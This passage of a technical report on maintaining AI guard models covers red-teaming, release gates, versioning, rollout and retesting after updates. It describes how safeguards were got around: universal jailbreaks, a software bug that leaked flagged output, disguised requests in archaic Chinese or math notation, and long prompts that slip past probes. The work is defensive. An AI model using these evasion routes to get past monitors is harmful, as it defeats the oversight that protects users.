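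Anthropic addressed the gap with a qualitative argument that the classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, and that the company could detect and repair the ones people did find. It expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It also promised to reassess the safeguards at least once a year and to review them before deploying a significantly different model.

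Much of this argument depends on rapid repair, and Anthropic had some evidence that it could work. It split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts into two halves by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. Attack success on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours.

The same patch raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Each rapid repair also creates another version that human red-teamers have not tested. The fastest successful participant in the public challenge needed about 33 hours, so a two-hour evaluation has to rely on known attacks and older red-teaming results.

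This is a reasonable argument for deploying the system while watching it closely. It does not establish that the new classifiers were as robust as the ones people had attacked for thousands of hours, and Anthropic does not claim that it does.

### Repeating the red-teaming for each design

Anthropic repeated the human red-teaming for each later design. Cunningham and colleagues compared four successive systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

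| System | Protected model | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
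| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The rates fall steadily, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. Suppose the first and last systems were equally robust and vulnerabilities turned up at random. The last system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries, so it would have had at most one of their 14 vulnerabilities about 15% of the time. The same calculation for the last two systems in the table gives about 50%.

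The test also changed between rounds. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and shifted rewards towards universal attacks. These changes should have made the red-teaming more effective, so the rates may understate how good the later systems are. The protected model changed too, but they argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

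A result also depends on who does the attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who carries over the statement "no universal jailbreak found" should therefore also state who searched, for how long and with what help.

### Synthetic tests and software faults

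Cunningham and colleagues learned from developing these systems that automated tests let developers try many changes quickly, but that a team relying only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit its classifiers to those test cases. They conclude that regular human red-teaming is still necessary. After many rounds of development, a high score on the same synthetic tests is therefore weaker evidence that the new version is close to the old one than it was at the start.

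Bugs in the surrounding software can be as useful to attackers as weaknesses in the classifier. During the prototype's red-teaming, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens of a harmful answer after the classifier had correctly flagged it.

Identical weights are therefore not enough to carry a result over. Two deployments of the same classifier could agree on every verdict for a fixed set of inputs and still differ in what reaches the user. After a software change, the developer has to repeat the end-to-end tests before relying on an old red-teaming result.

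## How are updated guard models released, versioned and withdrawn?

A release gate is the set of written conditions that a new version of a guard model must meet before it replaces the old one. Ming and colleagues describe such a gate in detail and give scores for six successive updates to a guard model that the security company Sangfor runs in production. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and the lead author did the work as an intern there, so this is largely a vendor's account of its own product. However, they published their test sets for the new threats, so others can check the scores for any model available to them.

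### Six updates in three months

Sangfor put the first version, v0, into production on March 30, 2026. It has 1.7 billion parameters and was built on a Qwen3 language model with about 200,000 records in Chinese and English. By June, v0 or its successors had missed 15 kinds of threat. Ming and colleagues follow six of them. Three are disguises for harmful requests (archaic Chinese, role-play and mathematical notation), and three are kinds of content the guard model had not learned to recognise (false claims about territory, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling).

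A system called SESG, short for Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails, produces each update. People spend about two hours confirming the threat and supplying at least 30 examples, and software does the rest:

1. Several language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. This takes about five hours.
2. Another language model checks the labels. The current guard model then classifies each example eight times, and the software keeps every example that it got wrong at least once or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones. This takes about three hours.
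3. Training starts again from the Qwen3 base model and uses all the data retained so far, which is a form of replay. This takes about six hours on eight H100 chips.

When the researchers left the easy examples out of the gambling update, F1 on that threat dropped from 98.6 to 90.1 and the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.8%.

Four of the six updates took about 16 hours, and the other two, which needed an extra training stage, took about 24. Sangfor's manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. SESG handled 14 of the 15 threats. The remaining one, an attack in a language with little training data, went to human staff after two failed attempts.

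### What the release gate lets through

The gate uses F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG writes new training examples and tries again. A version that scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat goes into production. Any other version goes through a corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed harm more heavily than false alarms, and is then tested again.

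The table shows F1 on five of the 15 test sets. The "published attack" rows use attacks that the researchers reproduced from other people's papers.

| Test set | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archaic Chinese, Sangfor's traffic (trained at v1) | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 95.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Archaic Chinese, published attack | 74.8 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
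| Mathematical notation, Sangfor's traffic (trained at v6) | 58.0 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 68.7 | 97.0 |
| Mathematical notation, published attack | 71.5 | 78.2 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 74.2 | 77.3 | 92.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 77.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |

After the guard model had trained on a threat that the gate covers, its score on Sangfor's own test for that threat never fell by more than 0.9 points in one release. The improvements over v0 are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers drew many of the test inputs from traffic that the deployed model had misclassified.

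The gate itself is much looser than these results. It compares each version only with the one before, so a threat that scored 95 could lose 5 points at each of the next six releases and end at 65 without any release failing. The table contains a small case of such a slide. On the published attack in archaic Chinese, F1 fell by 2.7 points at v4 and another 1.6 at v5. That test set has 500 harmful inputs and no harmless ones, so recall follows directly from F1:

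recall = F1 / (2 − F1)

By this formula, v3 caught 474 of the 500 attacks and v5 caught 435. Over the same two updates, the score on Sangfor's own archaic-Chinese test went up.

A five-point margin in F1 can also hide a larger loss of recall. Sangfor's test for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful inputs, and v3's score of 99.2 is consistent with two misses and no false alarms. With 14 misses and still no false alarms, the score would be 94.2, which would pass, but recall would have dropped from 98.4% to 89.1%. Separate limits on recall and the false positive rate would be easier to interpret.

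The gate does not cover threats that the guard model has not yet trained on, because there is no earlier result to protect. The published mathematical attack was one such threat at v2, when F1 on it fell by 7.4 points and the model caught 274 of 500 attacks instead of 321. The gate does not cover general benchmarks either. Ming and colleagues tracked six of them, and at v4 the score on OpenAI's moderation dataset dropped by 4.0 points before recovering most of the loss at v5. A five-point limit would have allowed that drop even if it had applied to the benchmark.

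Comparing only releases can miss a loss that occurs between them, as the corrective stage at v5 shows. Before that stage, the candidate scored 93.5 on role-play, too low for release. Afterwards it scored 98.4, and its scores on the four earlier threats also rose. But its F1 on mathematical notation, which the model would not learn until v6, fell from 73.2 to 68.7. Because v4 had scored 66.6, comparing it with v5 shows a gain of two points, although the corrective stage had undone about two-thirds of a larger gain. Some of this drop may be chance, since there was only one training run of each kind. A developer could still detect the drop by testing unfamiliar inputs before and after each training stage.

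### A fixed reference and its cost

If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Medical researchers call this accumulating loss bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem for diagnostic classifiers. They counted an update as acceptable if it improved sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) and was no more than five points worse on the other.

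In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the measure that fell alternating from one update to the next. Any single update could pass, but two in a row left both measures 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

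| Approval policy | Slowly worsening proposals | Improving, then alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing an update only with the latest version allowed the decline in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the first version prevented that decline, but in the second simulation this allowed an update to lose most of the later gains, because it could still beat the original. Comparing it with every approved version prevented both problems.

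The strictest policy is slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the simulated period under this policy, and 77.1% under one that compared each proposal only with the latest version. Feng and colleagues also suggest that no fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and that experts could do a full review every couple of years.

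A guard model developer could adapt this by keeping a reference version for each threat, the first version that passed the gate for it. No later version could score more than five points below either that reference or its own predecessor. If the reference scored 95 on a threat, no later release could score below 90. A single reference version for all threats would not work, because Sangfor's v0 scored 21.6 on false claims about territory and almost any later version would pass against that score.

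Fixed references take work to maintain because the developer has to keep several old versions in working order and run them on every test added later. When the policy changes, some of the old versions' verdicts become wrong by definition, and the developer has to choose new references. The rule will sometimes block an urgent patch because the score on an old threat has fallen by 5.1 points, so somebody needs the authority to accept that loss and record the reason. Using the best past score as the reference would be stricter, but the best of many scores is partly luck, so more updates would fail without having made the model worse.

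A fixed reference also helps little if the inputs change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the statistical guarantees behind such policies hold only if the data distribution stays the same. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where the better of two models changed over time, one of their guaranteed policies finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the first version would have given 77.3%. Attacks on guard models also change over time, so the developer has to keep the old tests in the gate and add new ones.

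### What a version record has to pin

A reference version is useful only if the developer can rerun it exactly as it was, which requires more than a copy of the weights.

| Part of the record | What it needs to contain |
|---|---|
| Weights | A checksum or commit identifier, and the numerical precision |
| Policy | The full text, the list of categories and the prompt template |
| Decision rules | The threshold for each category, plus any blocklists and routing rules |
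| Software | Library versions, the longest permitted input, and what happens if no verdict arrives |
| Protected model | Its version, above all if the guard model is a probe |
| Training | The base model or parent version, the data and the settings |
| Test results | The date, the version of each test set, and the score and verdict for every input |

A developer who stores each version's verdict on every input, not just the totals, can later count negative flips without rerunning the old version. Storing the scores as well lets the developer recount at a different threshold.

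The record should include the policy because customers can often set their own. IBM describes its Granite Guardian models as judging whether text meets specified criteria, which can include criteria beyond the built-in ones. Two customers with identical weights may therefore in effect be running different guard models.

A model's name and version number may not identify exactly what was tested. The configuration file in the public repository for IBM's *granite-guardian-3.1-8b* was 890 bytes soon after release, but 791 bytes in IBM's later listing under the same model name. Another change corrected a typing error in the description's sample code for computing probabilities. These changes may not have altered any verdicts, but if a test report gives only the name "Granite Guardian 3.1 8B", readers can't tell which configuration the testers used or which version of the sample code they copied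 to calculate the scores. The repository gives each change an identifier, which testers can cite in their reports.

### Dated names and "latest" names

Customers of a hosted guard model can't take a checksum of its weights, so they depend on the provider's model name to identify the version they are using. A dated name is meant to refer to one model for as long as the provider serves it. A "latest" name refers to whichever model the provider currently recommends, so the model can change even when the customer's software doesn't.

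OpenAI's moderation endpoint offers its free classifier under both a dated name, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and a moving name, omni-moderation-latest. The examples in OpenAI's guide use the moving name. The guide says that the company plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously, and that customers' own policies may need recalibration if they rely on the category scores. For instance, an application that blocks images with a violence score above 0.8 could start blocking more or fewer of them after an upgrade, even if its developer changed nothing.

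OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced the last major upgrade, a classifier built on GPT-4o that could read images and had two new categories for advice on wrongdoing. In an internal test of 40 languages, it improved on its predecessor in 98% of them, which implies that one language, not named in the announcement, did not improve. OpenAI also said that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models", which would make upgrades easier for customers with their own thresholds. That promise is about later models, and the current guide still includes the warning about recalibration.

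Extending a text-only category to images could also disrupt customers' rules, though less obviously. The guide says these categories return a score of zero when a customer sends only an image, so a rule that treats zero as harmless would receive real scores for the first time. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was working on such extensions.

A dated name lets the customer run the old and new models on the same inputs and choose new thresholds before switching. A moving name brings improvements sooner and without effort, but the customer may discover the change only from complaints. A small application that uses the provider's own yes-or-no flags may reasonably prefer the moving name. An application that sets its own thresholds is safer with the dated name, as long as someone is responsible for checking for new versions.

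Pinning a model does not keep its test results up to date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) appeared in June 2026, but its evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024, and it warns that they do not cover newer datasets or models. Average precision across thresholds, where 1 is perfect, ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These scores are useful for comparing versions, but a customer would need false positive rates to set a threshold, and the sheet gives none.

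### Silent changes and a service that closes

Perspective API is a free, general toxicity classifier that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1. Websites use it to moderate comments, and researchers have used it to measure the toxicity of language models. It is not a guard model, but its history shows what can happen when users can't pin a version.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored a public collection of about 100,000 prompts in February 2023 that the service had already scored by September 2020. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to harmless, and only 232 moved from harmless to toxic.

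Many of the changes look like corrections. A sentence about an Indonesian football club fell from a toxicity score of 0.87 to 0.01, and several sentences with technical words such as "IoT" stopped counting as toxic, while some sentences containing slurs rose from below 0.25 to above 0.6. But even an improvement can invalidate a comparison if some of the results come from the old version. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had kept each model's toxicity result from when it was tested. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, about six months after HELM's release, 13 of the 37 models got a different result and 24 changed rank. One moved from 35th place to 23rd.

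The service's maintainers had said they couldn't announce every update, and users had no way to call an earlier version. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a fixed collection of texts that HELM would score again whenever it added a model. If the control scores changed, HELM would rescore all the earlier models too.

Customers of a hosted guard model can do the same every day with a few hundred inputs. The set should include many inputs that score close to the threshold, since their verdicts change first. If scores are normally identical between runs, even a small difference suggests that the provider has changed something. Customers can't use the set to rule out changes on other kinds of input, and they need correct labels to tell whether a change was an improvement.

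A provider can also withdraw the service altogether. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day and says that the operators will not help directly with migration. After that date, nobody can use the service to score new text or check old results. A website that switches to another classifier also needs a new threshold. To choose one, it can run both classifiers on the same comments while the old service still works, and store the old scores for later comparisons.

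Open models, by contrast, are hard to withdraw. The description of IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* now directs readers to version 3.3, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep running with whatever weaknesses they have. However, anyone who kept a copy can still test it against newer versions.

### Losses in published version histories

Developers of open guard models usually publish a table of scores with each release, and these tables sometimes show losses that the announcement doesn't stress. IBM has released several versions of Granite Guardian in quick succession. *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, from IBM Research, describes GuardBench, a leaderboard created by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. At the time of that report, version 3.1 with eight billion parameters ranked first, version 3.0 of the same size second, and version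 3.2, with five billion, third. Version 3.2 has an average GuardBench score of 84.78, hardly more than the 84.33 of a version 3.1 model with only two billion parameters. Of the top three, the model with the highest version number was therefore the worst choice for detection, though its smaller size makes it cheaper to run.

The change from version 3.3 to version 4.1, which was released in April 2026, is more striking. These figures come from the model's page on Ollama, a service for running open models.

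| Test | Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Granite Guardian 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety on OOD inputs, F1 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Errors in an assistant's use of tools, balanced accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Following several instructions at once (IFEval), balanced accuracy | 0.458 | 0.844 |
| Following detailed instructions (InfoBench, GPT-4 labels), balanced accuracy | 0.585 | 0.726 |
| Following detailed instructions (InfoBench, human labels), balanced accuracy | 0.535 | 0.706 |

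Version 4.1 became far better at checking whether an answer follows instructions, but somewhat worse on the comparison's only test of harmful content, which is also the only test described as out-of-distribution. Because the scores are rounded, the loss could be anywhere from one to three points, and we can't tell whether it is due to chance without knowing the size of the test set. On these figures, a customer who uses the model only to screen for harm has little reason to upgrade and would do well to compare both versions on its own traffic first.

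Sometimes a loss has to be worked out. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for Meta's guard model, reports that on the public dataset XSTest it had the same F1 as Llama Guard 2 with a lower false positive rate. That sounds like a pure gain. But F1 can stay the same with fewer false alarms only if the model also catches less harm:

harmful inputs caught = F1 × (harmful inputs + false alarms) / (2 − F1)

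In an invented example, a test has 200 harmful inputs and both versions have an F1 of 0.88. If the old version raised 38 false alarms and the new one raises only 10, the number of harmful inputs caught falls from 187 to 165. Meta's trade-off may well suit most customers, and a small part of the difference could come from rounding. A customer who cares most about missed harm would still want recall listed separately.

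### Shadow running and staged rollout

A version that passes the gate has not yet handled live traffic. In shadow running, the operator sends a copy of each live input to the new version and records its verdict, while the old version still decides what users see. Reviewers can then label the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Shadow running also reveals slow responses, missing verdicts and other software faults before they affect users.

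Shadow testing can't fully reproduce a live release. If the new version would have blocked the first message of a conversation, the later messages would never have been sent, but they still appear in the shadow results. Attackers also don't respond to the new version, because they never see its verdicts.

In a staged rollout, the new version handles a small share of the traffic at first, such as 1%, and then progressively more. The operator should assign each account, rather than each message, to one version. If each message had an independent 5% chance of going to the new version, an attacker who had found a weakness in it could send the same message 20 times and have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of reaching it at least once. Assigning accounts also keeps the two versions from giving contradictory verdicts within one conversation.

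Rollback triggers are conditions, written down in advance, for returning to the old version, and some work much faster than others. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. If the false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, wrong blocks increase from about 100 a day to about 150. Random variation is about 10 either way, so the operator would see the difference on the first day if reviewers check the blocked messages.

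A loss of recall is much harder to detect. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the new version receives about ten harmful messages a day. A fall in recall from 90% to 80% would add one unreported miss a day and barely change the total number of flags. A week of rollout without apparent problems is therefore much weaker evidence about missed attacks than about false positives. The operator can partly make up for this by sending known harmful test prompts through the live system throughout the rollout and treating any unexpected pass as a trigger.

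### What a rollback reopens

Rolling back a faulty update also removes the patch it contained, which reopens the weakness the patch fixed. In Sangfor's case, returning from v2 to v1 would have cut F1 on false claims about territory from 99.0 to 24.6. Attackers may know the weakness well by then.

On OpenAI's moderation dataset, v4 scored 4.0 points lower than v3. Going back to v3 would have recovered those points but lowered F1 on gambling from 98.6 to 60.0. The next update recovered 3.2 of the 4.0 points without any loss on gambling. When a new update takes 16 to 24 hours, repairing the current version can be better than restoring the last one, unless the fault is too severe to leave in place for even a day.

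An operator who can't wait can run the old and new versions together for a while and block whatever either one flags. Recall is then at least as high as the better version's, and the false positive rate is at most the sum of the two versions' rates. This takes twice the computing power, and it doesn't help if the fault is too many false alarms. In that case the operator can go back to the old version and add a temporary rule for the threat the update addressed, or use the new version's verdicts only for the category it was meant to fix.

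A rollback has to restore the whole version record, because nobody has tested the old weights with the new version's threshold or policy text. Rollback is quicker if the old version is still running on standby than if engineers have to rebuild it from files during an incident.

The old version's test results will probably be out of date, because the developer is likely to have added tests since its release. Before the switch, the developer can run the current regression suite on both versions to find the threats that a rollback would reopen, and prepare temporary rules for them in advance.

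## How much retesting does each kind of change warrant?

Few developers can repeat every test after every update, and some updates don't require it. A change that can only add flags can't lower recall, so the developer can skip the tests on harmful inputs. A change that can both add and remove flags needs tests on both harmful and benign inputs, and evidence about similar changes helps the developer decide how many to run.

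### Changes that only add or only remove flags

If nothing else changes, lowering the threshold or adding a blocking rule can only add flags, so only harmless inputs need retesting. Raising the threshold or adding an exemption (a rule that lets certain inputs through) can only remove flags, so only harmful inputs need retesting.

A new threshold changes verdicts only on inputs that score between the old value and the new one, and stored scores show which inputs those are. Even a small increase can make the guard miss many more attacks if many score close to the threshold, as one attack family did in the detector that Tehabsim and colleagues tested.

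The same logic applies to some systems with two classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a probe that needs little compute first scores every prompt. The system passes prompts with scores up to a bottom threshold, flags those that reach a top threshold, and sends the rest to a language model to decide. Lowering either threshold can only add flags. Lowering the bottom one sends the language model some prompts that used to pass automatically, and lowering the top one flags some prompts that the language model might have cleared.

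Some changes look one-directional but aren't:

- **A rule with a milder action.** If the software stops at the first rule that matches, a new rule that only shows a warning can take over inputs that the guard model would have blocked.
- **A rule that edits the text.** Removing a suspicious phrase before the guard model reads the input can change the verdict either way.
- **A new line in the policy text.** Forbidding one more thing seems like adding a blocking rule, but any policy edit can change verdicts on other topics too.

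After a change that should only add flags, the developer can quickly check for such mistakes by rerunning a few hundred harmful inputs that the old version flagged. If any now passes, the change was not one-directional or the software has a fault.

### Compression changes more verdicts than accuracy suggests

Compression, which is meant to make a model cheaper to run without changing its behaviour, still warrants retesting. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed chat models with the originals on seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within about two percentage points under all six compression schemes, but up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the activations at 16, caused almost no such changes.

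The next table shows, for each compression method, the share of previously right answers that became wrong on a broad multiple-choice test.

| Chat model | 8-bit, bitsandbytes | 8-bit, SmoothQuant | 4-bit, GPTQ | 4-bit, bitsandbytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.7% | 16.9% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.0% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| Yi, 34 billion | 1.6% | 36.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% |

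Two 8-bit quantization methods changed 1.6% and 36.4% of the same model's right answers, so the number of bits is a poor guide to the damage. A developer also can't assume that a method that worked on one guard model will work on the next.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the pattern to the gap in probability between a model's best and second-best answers. Compression adds small errors to these probabilities, which can reverse the answers' order when the gap is narrow. Wrong answers tend to have narrower gaps, so they change more often, and enough of them become right to keep accuracy steady.

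A score close to the threshold is a guard model's equivalent of a narrow gap. Compression should therefore mostly change verdicts on borderline inputs, such as disguised attacks and harmless questions that resemble attacks. It can also raise the false positive rate without changing the average score. For example, if the scores of harmless inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. If compression then adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the scores rises to √(1 + 0.3²), or about 1.04, and the false positive rate rises to 1.3%.

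An operator who downloads a compressed model often has only the publisher's figures to judge it by. These usually include the KL divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's probabilities have moved from the original's. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) tested how well such figures predict changed decisions in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 general language models. When two copies came from different models and were measured on different texts, the one with the lower KL divergence had changed more decisions in 11% of comparisons. The one with the lower total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, had changed more decisions in 1%. The share of changed decisions was also close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

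For a guard model with two labels, total variation is the average change in the probability of "unsafe". Felicio did not test guard models, and the ratio may not hold for those whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, because a score change from 0.02 to 0.05 adds to total variation without changing the verdict. A developer who has both versions should count the changed verdicts directly.

There is little direct evidence on guard models. *SafeVision*, which presents an image guard model, reports that 4-bit compression of the intermediate results the model stores while running made it slightly faster but slightly worsened its performance. The test left the weights uncompressed, so it provides little evidence about weight compression, which is more common.

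### Probes depend on the model they read

A probe's test results apply to the probe together with the protected model whose activations it reads. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in test conversations, at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations.

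That figure would not carry over to Beam's successor, but the labelled data could be reused. To train the probe, the researchers ran stored conversations through Beam and recorded its activations, and some of those conversations came from other models. A developer can do the same with each new protected model without labelling anything again. Sometimes the developer has to train a new probe. Shire and Kim had to leave out the move from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the two models' activation vectors have different lengths, so the old probe did not work on the new model.

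When the old probe still runs, its threshold is the first thing to check. Shire and Kim's best-known cases are rises in false positives, but a threshold can also become too strict. When they replaced one version of the chat model Mistral with the next, the false positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, which an operator would probably have seen as an improvement, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, which suggests that the problem was mainly the threshold.

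Shire and Kim propose a check that needs only stored harmless prompts. The developer scores them before and after the update and computes

estimated ratio = tail((T − μ_new) / σ_new) / tail((T − μ_old) / σ_old)

where T is the threshold, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and tail(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. With a threshold of 2.33, an old mean of 0 and an old standard deviation of 1, the old false positive rate is about 1%. If the new mean is 0.3 and the new standard deviation is 1.1, the estimate is 3.3%, more than three times as high.

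The check raises an alarm if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Over 156 comparisons, it caught 91.8% of the cases in which the false positive rate had really doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 89.8% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9%.

Resetting the threshold on the same harmless prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This fix needs no new labels, but it works only if nobody has tampered with the stored prompts. The developer still needs labelled harmful inputs to measure recall.

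Duan found that compressing the protected model never pushed a probe's AUROC below 0.70 in 840 comparisons, while fine-tuning it did so in 13.75% of cases. Duan therefore recommends retesting probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after compression. The results also varied with what the probe was for. Across all updates, probes that detect private information lost at least 0.05 of AUROC in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for those that detect harmful requests and 8% for those that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that merely look unsafe.

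Duan also repaired damaged probes with realignment, a mathematical map that converts the new model's activations back into the old model's form. Realignment restored enough AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, but a realigned probe also needs a new threshold. When Shire and Kim fitted the map in one common way, the false positive rate at the old threshold was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tried.

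Probes can also fail when no model changes. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on attacks embedded in very long ones, up to about a million tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the text | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% |
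| Redesigned probe, trained only on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% |

With either of the first two probes, raising the maximum input length would give nearly any attack a way past the monitor, though an operator might see the change as a settings adjustment.

### A retesting schedule

The following schedule combines the logic and evidence for each kind of update. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A "full OOD round" means new tests on unfamiliar inputs, in which people attack the new version itself, and "suite" means the regression suite.

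| Kind of update | What it can break | Least testing | What forces a full OOD round | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold or added blocking rule | Harmless inputs | Harmless traffic and harmless inputs that resemble attacks | Nothing, unless a previously flagged input now passes | Logic alone |
| Higher threshold or added exemption | Recall | All harmful tests and recorded attacks | A loss of recall on an unfamiliar attack type or language | Tehabsim and colleagues, on one detector |
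| Policy text | Any verdict | Whole suite, with labels revised to fit the new policy | Changed verdicts on topics that the edit did not concern | None direct; Young varied prompt templates |
| Small fine-tune | Old threats, harmless inputs in the patched format, score levels | Whole suite, attacks that failed before, and a check of the threshold | A loss on a withheld attack type or language, or an old attack that now works | Akhi, and Ming and colleagues, on guard models |
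| New harm category | Neighbouring categories | As for a small fine-tune, plus inputs on the new category's border | As for a small fine-tune, or a loss in any old category | Mo and colleagues, on guard models |
| Full retraining | Any verdict | Whole suite, a sealed set and a fresh automated search for attacks | More negative flips than a new random seed causes, or a loss on a withheld type | Xie and colleagues, on other text classifiers |
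| New base model | Everything | Full OOD round and a new threshold | Always due | Liu and colleagues, on successive Llama Guards |
| Compression | Verdicts near the threshold | Both versions on the whole suite, with flips counted in each slice | More negative flips on unfamiliar harmful inputs than the limit allows | Dutta and colleagues, on chat models |
| Serving software | What reaches the guard model and the user | End-to-end tests and a rerun of stored inputs | A longer input limit, or changed verdicts that engineers can't explain | Kramár and colleagues, on probes |
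| Protected model, with a guard model that reads text | Verdicts on the new model's answers | A labelled sample of those answers and end-to-end tests | Recall or false positives outside their limits | None |
| Protected model, with a probe | The threshold, and sometimes the ranking | A new threshold, then the whole suite | A retrained probe, or a loss of recall that a new threshold doesn't repair | Shire and Kim; Duan |

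The row for policy text has the weakest evidence relative to its importance. Policy changes matter because some guard models let customers rewrite the policy at will, but Young's templates changed the wording around the input, not the definition of harm. A developer who keeps both versions of the policy can at least run the guard model with each and read every verdict that changed.

The row for serving software covers changes with very different effects. An implementation error once let users read part of an answer that Anthropic's classifier had already flagged, whereas moving to different hardware may change almost nothing. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU, the activations differed slightly, but the false positive rate stayed within 0.3% of its old value. Rerunning stored inputs is enough to tell such cases apart.

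When a developer releases several changes together, the strictest of their rows applies. Lowering the threshold no longer guarantees that recall won't fall if the same release includes a fine-tune, because the new weights may have lowered some scores by more than the threshold fell.

Passing the minimum set of tests is a reason to release an update, but it does not show that the earlier red-teaming result still holds for the new version. The test record should therefore name the last version that human red-teamers attacked.

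### One month of updates

Suppose a developer has a test suite of 20,000 harmless and 6,000 harmful inputs (all numbers here are invented). Red-teamers spent 400 hours attacking the current version of the guard model last month, and the developer kept 5,000 of their failed attempts.

In the first week, the developer lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.45. The stored scores show that the guard model will flag 260 of the harmless inputs instead of 200, which raises the false positive rate from 1.0% to 1.3%, still below the developer's limit of 1.5%. A reviewer reads the 60 new false alarms in an afternoon. The developer reruns the harmful tests only as a quick check, and last month's red-teaming result still holds.

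In the second week, users report a disguise that the guard model misses. The developer fine-tunes the model on a mix of old training data and 500 new examples, half of which are harmless text in the same disguise. Recall on held-out examples of the disguise rises from 20% to 94%, and no slice in the suite loses more than its limit. All 5,000 recorded attempts still fail, so the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 0.06% of similar attempts would now succeed. The developer releases the patch after a day of testing.

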